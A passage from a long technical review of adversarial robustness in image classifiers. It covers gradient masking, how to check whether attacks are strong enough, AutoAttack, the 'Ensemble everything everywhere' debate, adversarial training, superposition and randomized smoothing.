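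They then copied each trained network's weights into a network of the same design that computes gradients in the usual way. Attacks generated using the copy were much stronger, and Lin and Sengupta concluded that the apparent robustness was largely an artifact. The same thing happened with non-spiking networks, so the random matrices were the cause, not the spikes. A white-box attacker has no reason to use the training method's gradients, because a network's outputs depend on its weights, however it learned them.

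This result doesn't refute Luu and Luu, who trained their networks with ordinary surrogate gradients. Lin and Sengupta even found that spiking networks resisted their improved one-step attack better than non-spiking ones, which they attribute to spikes being all-or-nothing. Their attacks were fairly weak, though. PGD took only three steps of 0.07, a total of 0.21, while the largest limit they tested on MNIST was 0.38.

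### More steps, less robustness

In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing sparse gradients. They argue that the vulnerable neurons in a spiking network are those whose potential is close to the threshold, since a small change can determine whether they spike. Their method penalizes such potentials during training and adds random noise to the neurons. Moving potentials away from the threshold should make spikes more stable, but it also moves the potentials away from the peak of the surrogate gradient, which makes the gradients available to an attacker sparser. The method could therefore produce real robustness, gradient masking or both.

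Wang and colleagues ran PGD for different numbers of steps on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | No defense | Their method | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 14.1% | 51.4% | 39.1% | 63.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.0% | 11.7% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0% | 6.1% | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 1.5% | 14.4% | 24.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 20.1% |

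The method alone protects well against a one-step attack but hardly at all against a 40-step one. It does better when combined with adversarial training, but accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped. Going from 7 to 40 steps lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points for adversarial training alone and by 22 for the combination, so an even longer attack might remove most of the combination's remaining advantage.

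Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on CIFAR-100. The penalty, meant to make gradients sparser, raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 5.9% to 17.1%, but under 40-step PGD only from 0.0% to 0.5%. When they added the penalty to a stronger form of adversarial training, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell slightly, from 6.9% to 6.2%. The noise raised it to 9.1%, but some of that gain may come from randomness that the attack didn't average out.

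In these networks, sparser gradients mostly made short attacks fail. SEW-ResNet may be different, since it kept far more accuracy at 7 steps than Wang and colleagues' method did without adversarial training. But 7 steps are too few to tell, and running 40 or 400 would take little compute.

### What else differs between architectures

Even a strong attack can't show that an architecture causes robustness if the networks being compared differ in other ways. Vision transformers are an example. They cut a picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch influences the others, while the older convolutional networks combine neighboring pixels. Several 2021 papers reported that transformers were more robust to attacks, and some credited attention.

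Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these comparisons used models of different sizes and different training recipes. When they matched both, convolutional networks that borrowed parts of the transformer recipe were as robust to adversarial attacks as transformers. Transformers kept an advantage on pictures unlike the training data, which further experiments traced to the architecture. So attention seems to explain robustness to unfamiliar pictures but not to adversarial attacks.

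The training recipe matters for Bayesian networks too. In one comparison by Bortolussi and colleagues, the HMC network had 91.4% accuracy on ordinary digits and the standard network had 98.4%, so the two had not learned the task equally well. The prior is also part of the recipe. Blaas and Roberts (2021), cited by Feng and colleagues, found that a tight prior makes a network less sensitive to its input, and therefore more robust, but also less able to fit the data. Some of a Bayesian network's robustness might then come from a tight prior rather than from averaging.

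Widening a network can have a similar effect. In Bortolussi and colleagues' experiment with points on a line, widening the ordinary, non-Bayesian network from 16 to 512 neurons cut its average slope away from the line from 0.43 to 0.12. Anyone who compared a wide Bayesian network with a narrow ordinary one would therefore attribute part of the effect of width to Bayesian averaging.

Much of the evidence also comes from small data sets, partly because HMC can't handle large networks. Feng and colleagues note that many defenses that work on MNIST fail on harder data. Bortolussi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Accuracy under PGD was 86% for HMC on MNIST but 64% on Fashion-MNIST, even though the attacker's limit was half as large on Fashion-MNIST.

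The most consistent bias in favor of new architectures comes from testing them with attacks designed for old ones. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found that a Bayesian network was significantly more robust to adversarial examples generated against an ordinary network. But such examples lose some of their effect on almost any other network. A fair comparison would also generate examples against the Bayesian network and try them on the ordinary one, which might look robust too.

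## How can we tell whether an attack was strong enough?

A failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable model. Suppose 20 of 100 test pictures are safe, meaning they have no adversarial example within the limit. An attack that finds adversarial examples for 95% of the other 80 will fail on 4 of them and on the 20 safe pictures, so 83% of its failures are on safe pictures. An attack that finds them for only 4% of the 80 will fail on about 97 pictures in total. Only 21% of those are safe, hardly more than the 20% of all the pictures that are safe.

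An attack's failure doesn't always support an explanation of why a model is robust. For example, if a blur filter happens to stop the attack from working properly, the failure is not evidence that the filter removes the attacker's changes.

The five warning signs of gradient masking can miss a flaw that all the attacks share. A positive control tests the attack by running it on a model known to be vulnerable. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommended trying any newly invented attack on deliberately broken models. They also recommended removing a defense's protective parts and confirming that the attack defeats what remains. If a defense uses random numbers, they recommended fixing those numbers and checking that the attack then works.

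These controls are useful, but PGD's easy success against a classifier without the blur filter doesn't show that PGD works when the filter is there. A better control would keep the filter in place and plant an adversarial example behind it.

### A unit test for attacks

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a control of this kind. They call it a unit test, after the small tests that programmers use to check one piece of code at a time. It works as follows:

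1. Take a test picture and make two sets of randomly altered copies. The inner copies stay well within the attacker's limit, and the boundary copies are exactly at the limit.
2. Run all the copies through every layer of the defended network except the last, and record the results. These layers stay exactly as they were.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the inner copies from the boundary copies. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
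4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original's, because some attacks fail merely when scores are very large or very small.
5. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the unaltered picture, which the network labels "inner". Every boundary copy is within the limit and gets the other label, so adversarial examples certainly exist.

The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs 95% to pass. The evaluator also tries about as many random changes as the attack has steps. If the attack does no better than these random changes, it is probably weak.

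The staircase classifier shows how the test exposes masking. With the input at 0.46, an inner copy at 0.48 scores 0.4 and a boundary copy at 0.52 scores 0.5, so a new last layer can separate them with a score threshold of 0.45. The slope at 0.46 is still zero, so PGD never moves and fails the test. Forty random guesses between 0.40 and 0.52 would almost certainly succeed.

Defenses that detect and reject adversarial images need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples are ones the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the second version the attack has to find a planted example that the detector rejects.

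### What the test found

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. The test led to the discovery that the other two were also weak.

One of the defenses, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack, but the attack scored only 4% on the test. The evaluation code had left the batch-normalization layers in training mode, so the network behaved differently during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 100%, and the defense's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

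The other new case was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack did not target the detector, and it scored 26% on the first version of the test and 63% on the second. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defense's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the network away from its predicted label instead of the correct label, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this flaw because the rebuilt network is always right about the unaltered picture. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy for passing it to mean much.

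Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defenses also failed the test. A mediocre attack can break a weak defense, so a low score doesn't cast doubt on an attack's successes, but it does make the attack's failures weaker evidence that a defense is robust.

Evaluators can adjust the test's difficulty, for instance by adding inner copies to make it harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random guessing. This gives evaluators some freedom to choose a test that their attack will pass, and the comparison with guessing is the main safeguard against that. The study can't show how often the test would wrongly fail a sound evaluation, because all thirteen defenses were breakable.

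### AutoAttack

Most papers rely on a standard set of attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning for each new defense.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with a step of twice the perturbation limit. At set intervals, they halve the step and return to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

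The two versions of PGD differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which can fail when a network's scores are large. If the scores for three classes are 500, 300 and 100, the computed probability of the first class is exactly 1 and the gradient is zero. The other uses a ratio:

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct class's score, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the first class is correct, the scores above give −200/400 = −0.5. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 also give −0.5, so making all the scores larger no longer hides the gradient. One CIFAR-10 network kept 80% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of the attack, but only 41% against the ratio version.

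Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from an attack that required far more computation. Accuracy under AutoAttack was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomized defenses.

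This is an impressive record for a tool with fixed settings, but Croce and Hein recommend it only as a "minimal test". Results on k-winners-take-all networks, which mask gradients on purpose, show why. AutoAttack reduced one such network's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, mostly through Square Attack, while FAB failed on every picture. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues wrote specifically for this design reduced the accuracy of a network of the same kind to almost zero.

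### Defeating all four attacks at once

A model can defeat AutoAttack by combining masking, which stops gradient attacks, with randomness, which stops Square Attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes how easily this can happen. The researchers put a small denoising network, or front end, before an ordinary classifier. They trained only the front end, using adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a very small learning rate. The front end had no rounding or other step that blocks gradients, and it even had a shortcut connection, which usually helps gradients flow.

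They also built ensembles that choose one of three models at random for each prediction. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where all of these models are right about 91% or 92% of the time without an attack:

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0% | 1% | not run |
| With front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

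The front end changes pictures very little, so an attacker can use BPDA to ignore it when computing gradients. This attack defeated the front end both alone and in the ensemble. AutoAttack's gradient attacks, averaged over the randomness, left the same ensemble with 70% accuracy even when combined with Square Attack.

The masking was more extreme when the classifiers had undergone light adversarial training. One such ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made without the front end reduced it to 18.2%. The best model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, had 71.1% at the time. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on them. When they do, AutoAttack prints a warning that is easy to miss and suggests a version for randomized models that contains only gradient attacks. That version leaves out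 Square Attack, the part most likely to reveal masking.

Gomes proposed ways to measure the degree of masking and treated AutoAttack as the closest available measure of true robustness. By that standard, the ensemble with 90.8% accuracy would have looked extremely robust.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, argued that adversarial examples exist because networks learn to classify pictures slightly differently from people. They suggested that human vision might be robust partly because the eye never sees a single still frame. It makes tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades, and it sees an object at varying levels of sharpness as the gaze moves around a scene. Their defense imitates this and has three parts:

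- **Several resolutions.** The network receives four copies of each picture at once, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and then enlarged again. Each copy gets random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes in contrast and color.
- **Predictions from many layers.** Simple classifiers attached to the intermediate layers each make their own prediction. When an attack on the final layer turned a dog into a car, most of the earlier layers still saw a dog.
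- **A robust voting rule.** The defense combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. Its inspiration was the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

To see how CrossMax works, suppose three predictors score "dog" and "car". An attacker has fooled the first, which gives 2 and 10. The others give 3 and 1, and 4 and 1. The averages are 3 for dog and 4 for car, so the fooled predictor decides the answer. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score, which leaves −8 and 0, 0 and −2, and 0 and −3. It then subtracts each class's highest score, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally it takes the median for each class, which is 0 for dog and −2 for car, so the answer is dog. (For the layers of a single network, the defense uses the third-highest score instead of the median.)

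The rule also makes gradients less useful to an attacker. In this example, a small change in the third predictor's scores has no effect on the result, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker how to fool that predictor. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker", because the predictor that matters keeps changing during the attack. They saw this as an advantage, but it is also a reason to expect gradient masking.

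Without any adversarial training, the strongest version kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 result, measured on 128 images, was about level with the top three models on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 result was five percentage points above the best model there. Both results came from the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which does not include Square Attack.

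Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested variants of CrossMax on an ensemble of ten networks at a limit of 4/255. Accuracy was 22% with the two subtractions in the usual order and 0% with the order reversed. They ran a similar comparison on the full defense and took it to confirm that the method was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients". But changing the rule also changes the attack's gradients, so the comparison has the same problem as removing the blur filter.

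### Recognizable gradients

The most striking evidence for the defense was that attacks on it produced recognizable shapes, such as the cat-like features mentioned earlier, instead of noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

In the first version of their critique, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang and colleagues called the defense's recognizable gradients perhaps more convincing evidence than its resistance to strong attacks. Robust models often have recognizable gradients, but that doesn't mean a model with such gradients is robust. Suppose 10 of 100 models are robust and 9 of those 10 have recognizable gradients. If 18 of the 90 vulnerable models have them too, only 9 of the 27 models with recognizable gradients, or a third, are robust.

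The original paper contained a reason to doubt the hypothesis. As a by-product, Fort and Lakshminarayanan made recognizable pictures by attacking ordinary, undefended pretrained networks. They only had to build the attack's changes out of patterns at several resolutions. Processing pictures at several resolutions may therefore be enough to make gradients recognizable, whether or not the network is robust. Turning a blank image into a cat also takes a large change, so it is weak evidence about whether a change of 8/255 can fool the network.

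The unit test showed more clearly that the original attack was too weak. The attack found the planted adversarial example in only 60% of the tests, far below the 95% needed to pass. Once corrected, the adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues reduced accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, much like the fall from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10.

### The error in the refutation

The first version of the critique, posted on November 22, 2024, reported accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes, and got different results. He then found the reason in the critics' code, as he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025).

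The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. The code limited each round's changes to 8/255, but each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the changes could add up. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. Twenty rounds allowed up to 160/255. By the sixteenth round, the attacker could in principle have turned any picture uniform gray.

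Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with Fort's diagnosis on December 10. Two days later, Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake". The correction weakened the result but didn't reverse it, since 11% and 14% are still far below 62% and 48%.

It is less clear how much robustness remains. The corrected figures come from 100 test images, so the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 6% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and 8% to 22% on CIFAR-100. An undefended network's accuracy would fall to zero, so the defense may offer a little protection, though a better attack might remove it. Fort also objects that the critics attacked a simple demonstration version. For a stronger version, he measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack at the correct limit. That is higher than the corrected 14%, but still seems well below the 46%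 the original paper reported for a model of this type.

Fort also objects that some successful attacks shouldn't count because they fool people too. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of classes. Most people saw a road where the original was a house, and a mountain where the original was the sea. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. But two pictures are very little evidence, and CIFAR pictures are so small that some are ambiguous even when unaltered. Showing the original pictures to another audience would help determine whether the alterations or the pictures' ambiguity misled people.

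### Checking the attack's output

The unit test could not have caught the critics' bug, because an attack that exceeds the limit will find the planted examples even more easily. Checking the size of the changes within each round would not have helped either, because the code already did that but measured the changes from the wrong picture.

The corrected critique describes a check that uses two separate scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the altered pictures. The second loads them with the originals, measures the largest change, and gets the defended model's answers. It needs only a few lines and doesn't depend on how the attack works, so an error in the attack is unlikely to affect it. Publishing the pictures as well as the code would let the defense's designers run the check themselves.

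Attacks could also be tested on a negative control, a model on which they should fail, and certified models suit this well. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit network with a proof that it classifies at least 93.32% of the test pictures correctly even when each pixel can change by up to 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy is between the two figures. An attack that pushed accuracy below 93.32% would have to exceed the limit or contain some other error. Two rounds of the critics' faulty attack would have allowed changes of up to 0.6, so running it on this network would almost certainly have revealed the error.

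## Which explanations have survived, and why?

Zhang and colleagues name three approaches to robustness that have lasted: adversarial training, certification, and randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input. They write that other empirical defenses "all end up broken without exception". This slightly overstates the record, since ME-Net and a few others kept some accuracy. "Ensemble everything everywhere" would have been a fourth approach, but it did not survive adaptive attacks.

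### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues looked instead for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each picture:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the attacker's change to the input, S is the set of changes the threat model allows, and E is the average over the training data. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on a picture and 3.0 on its worst altered version, while a second set has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training favors the first set, which has the lower loss on the original picture, and adversarial training favors the second, which has the lower loss on the altered one.

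Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, they took seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point, keeping every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Then they adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

Mądry and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial training works is partly true by definition. If the loss is small even for the worst allowed change to an input, no attack within the threat model can succeed. The rest depends on two empirical assumptions, that projected gradient descent (PGD) comes close to finding the worst change and that training on the changes it finds lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem supports the second assumption for smooth functions, but neural networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD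 finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the loss fell steadily during training.

The network also has to be large enough for training against PGD to work. In experiments on handwritten digits, small networks that learned the task in ordinary training gave the same answer to every picture when trained this way.

The robustness claim has held up well. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD and invited others to attack their models. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, and RobustBench now lists 44.04% under AutoAttack.

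Later versions of adversarial training have done much better. In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures. It is a very large network from 2024, trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images. An attacker can still fool it on about 20 of every 100 pictures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the same leaderboard, none of them published after 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models.

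Athalye and colleagues had two reservations about adversarial training. It was hard to do on ImageNet, a dataset of larger and more varied images, and training only against changes capped per pixel gave limited robustness to other kinds of change. Scale is now less of a problem, since *VanillaBench* lists 30 robust ImageNet models, though at the smaller cap of 4/255. The second reservation still seems right. Even for the same kind of change, Mądry and colleagues' digit network lost accuracy sharply just beyond the cap used in training.

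### Additions to adversarial training

Some designers have added a second mechanism to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. A "stable neural ODE" replaces part of the network with a differential equation designed to settle back after a disturbance. RobustBench has results for three such models, and for the networks they started from:

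| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, each of the three additions seemed to raise accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. Under the best attack on each, accuracy fell below that of the original network. The best attack on MeanSparse used BPDA, and the best attack on the neural ODE combined AutoAttack with adversarial examples made on the original network. The smallest difference, 0.6 points, might disappear if someone attacked the original network equally hard. Even so, none of the additions has a demonstrated benefit, and nearly all of the robustness came from adversarial training.

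### What does the training change inside the network?

Mądry and colleagues explain robustness in terms of the loss and the attack, not what the network learns. Researchers still disagree about what it learns, partly because they disagree about why ordinary networks are vulnerable.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks rely on patterns that really do predict the right answer but that an attacker can easily reverse. They define a feature f as a function that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

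useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose two features both have an average agreement of 0.5. One responds to the shape of an animal, and an attacker can lower its agreement by only 0.2, to 0.3. The other responds to a faint texture, and an attacker can lower its agreement by 2, to −1.5, so that it points to the wrong class. Adversarial training favors the shape, which ordinary training does not, because relying on the texture produces large losses under attack.

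To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each original picture, they took another picture at random and changed it until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. An ordinary network trained on the results, without any adversarial examples, had good accuracy on normal test pictures and resisted attacks. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's features instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. This is a better control than removing a blur filter, because the two networks trained on these sets have the same design and training method and differ only in their data.

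Their other experiment is more surprising. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly so that an ordinary network called it a cat, and labeled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabeled. They then trained a new network on it and tested the network on normal pictures with correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
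| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call real dogs cats. A network can reach 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, only by learning something from the small alterations that also holds for normal pictures.

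The experiments show that networks use features that are useful but fragile. They don't show that every adversarial example depends on such features, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### The superposition account

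A rival account attributes the problem to how networks store features. A layer with 20 neurons can store up to 20 features in directions at right angles to each other, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. Storing more features than that, in directions that overlap, is called superposition. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap slightly with "dog ears", so that raising one of them by 1 raises the reading for ears by 0.1. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.05 raises the reading by 50 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.25. Normal pictures rarely activate so many features together, so the overlap does little harm until someone attacks.

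Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one pair of networks, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Their main results come from a one-step attack, which would normally be a serious weakness, but they also used an attack derived mathematically for these networks and found a correlation of about 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability.

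The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a layer's activity into individual features, reconstructed the activity better in the more robust versions, as expected if robust networks have less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than normal ones, with 2.8 times as many in the last stage under the PGD attack. However, attacks could activate more features for reasons other than superposition, and better reconstruction is only an indirect sign of less superposition.

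*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. The effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. On simple tasks with capacity to spare, the number of features can grow instead.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features to predict attacks on small linear networks. The input changes they calculated as optimal closely matched those found by PGD, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When they gave the network enough room to store every class separately, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

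They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions, the overlap between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have plenty of room for ten classes, yet PGD reduces their accuracy to zero, so crowding among the classes can't be the main cause of their vulnerability. A network can also use few dimensions without a narrow layer. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Crowding among features in earlier layers might also matter, but it is harder to measure.

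Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and the same seems to be true of fragile features in the data. In their small networks, every input value is genuine evidence for its class, and the vulnerability comes from compression alone. Ilyas and colleagues analyze a simple statistical classifier that compresses nothing, and it is vulnerable because some directions in the data are informative but easy to change. Real networks could have both problems, in proportions that nobody has measured. The 44% or 47% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' model keeps under attack would be the same whichever explanation is right.

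### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. They add random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy with f, and answer with the most common class:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise level σ is the same for every pixel value. The base classifier has to cope with noisy pictures, so they train it on them. If it gives the top class A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B, then g gives the same answer for every change whose size is less than

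R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.125 · (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.32

Within a certified L2 radius of 0.32, an attacker could change a single pixel value by up to 0.32, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 0.0058 each, about 1.5/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than five times the certified radius.

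The proof is short when there are only two classes. An attacker's change δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Before the shift, f answers A on 90% of the cloud, and nothing else is known about f. Cohen and colleagues therefore ask which possible f would do worst after the shift. It turns out to be one that divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that every bit of the shift pushes copies toward the wrong side. For that f, the probability of A after the shift is

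Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the base classifier's most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25, and the base classifier answers A with 90% probability. For the base classifier most vulnerable to attack, changing the input by 0.2 in L2 distance lowers that probability to 68%, so A still wins. The probability falls to 50% at 0.32 and 37% at 0.4. Any other base classifier that starts at 90% does at least as well, so no attack smaller than 0.32 can change the answer. No formula based only on these probabilities could guarantee a larger radius, because some base classifier with the same probabilities would fail beyond it.

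Cohen and colleagues' proof itself explains why the noise makes the model robust. A small shift can move only a limited share of the cloud across a boundary, and the formula gives the limit. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about f and has unlimited computing power. Random resizing and padding also used randomness, but its designers argued that the attacker couldn't predict the draw. Earlier researchers had proposed similar noise-averaging methods without a guarantee, so the new part was mainly the proof.

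On ImageNet, the method certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. The model with the best result at 0.5 correctly classified 67% of unaltered images, while the best model at 3.0 correctly classified only 44%.

### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only changes smaller than R, measured in one particular way. Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixels by a lot, so the rotation usually falls far outside the radius even though the picture looks much the same. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on smoothing with other kinds of noise, which can certify differently shaped sets of changes, along with negative results on what smoothing can achieve. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a model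 that labels a dog as a truck may be certified to keep giving that wrong answer.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. In everyday use the model would average fewer copies and decline to answer when the vote is close. An attacker can then use a change slightly smaller than R to bring the vote near 50% and force the model to abstain, although its answer never becomes wrong.

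The theorem also applies only to a program that meets its assumptions. Suppose a programming error makes the real noise level 0.20 while the formula still uses 0.25. With p_A at 0.9, the program reports a radius of 0.32, but the correct radius is 0.26. Attacking the finished program or checking the noise could expose the error, but rechecking the proof would not.

Other certification methods avoid sampling. They work through a network layer by layer and track every value that an allowed change could produce. RobustBench lists one such CIFAR-10 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack reduces the model's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, about half as many as the best adversarially trained model.

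### What separates the survivors from the failures?

The surviving explanations made exact and fairly modest claims. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and Cohen and colleagues stated a radius and an error rate for each image. But modesty alone doesn't help much. PixelDefend claimed about as much as Mądry and colleagues did, and k-winners-take-all claimed far less for its ordinarily trained network, but neither claim survived.

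A more useful test is whether an explanation gives a reason to expect robustness against an attacker who always finds the worst allowed change. The explanations for k-winners-take-all and random padding fail this test because they only describe why adversarial examples are hard to find. The proof for smoothing holds against such an attacker, and the objective of adversarial training is to do well against one.

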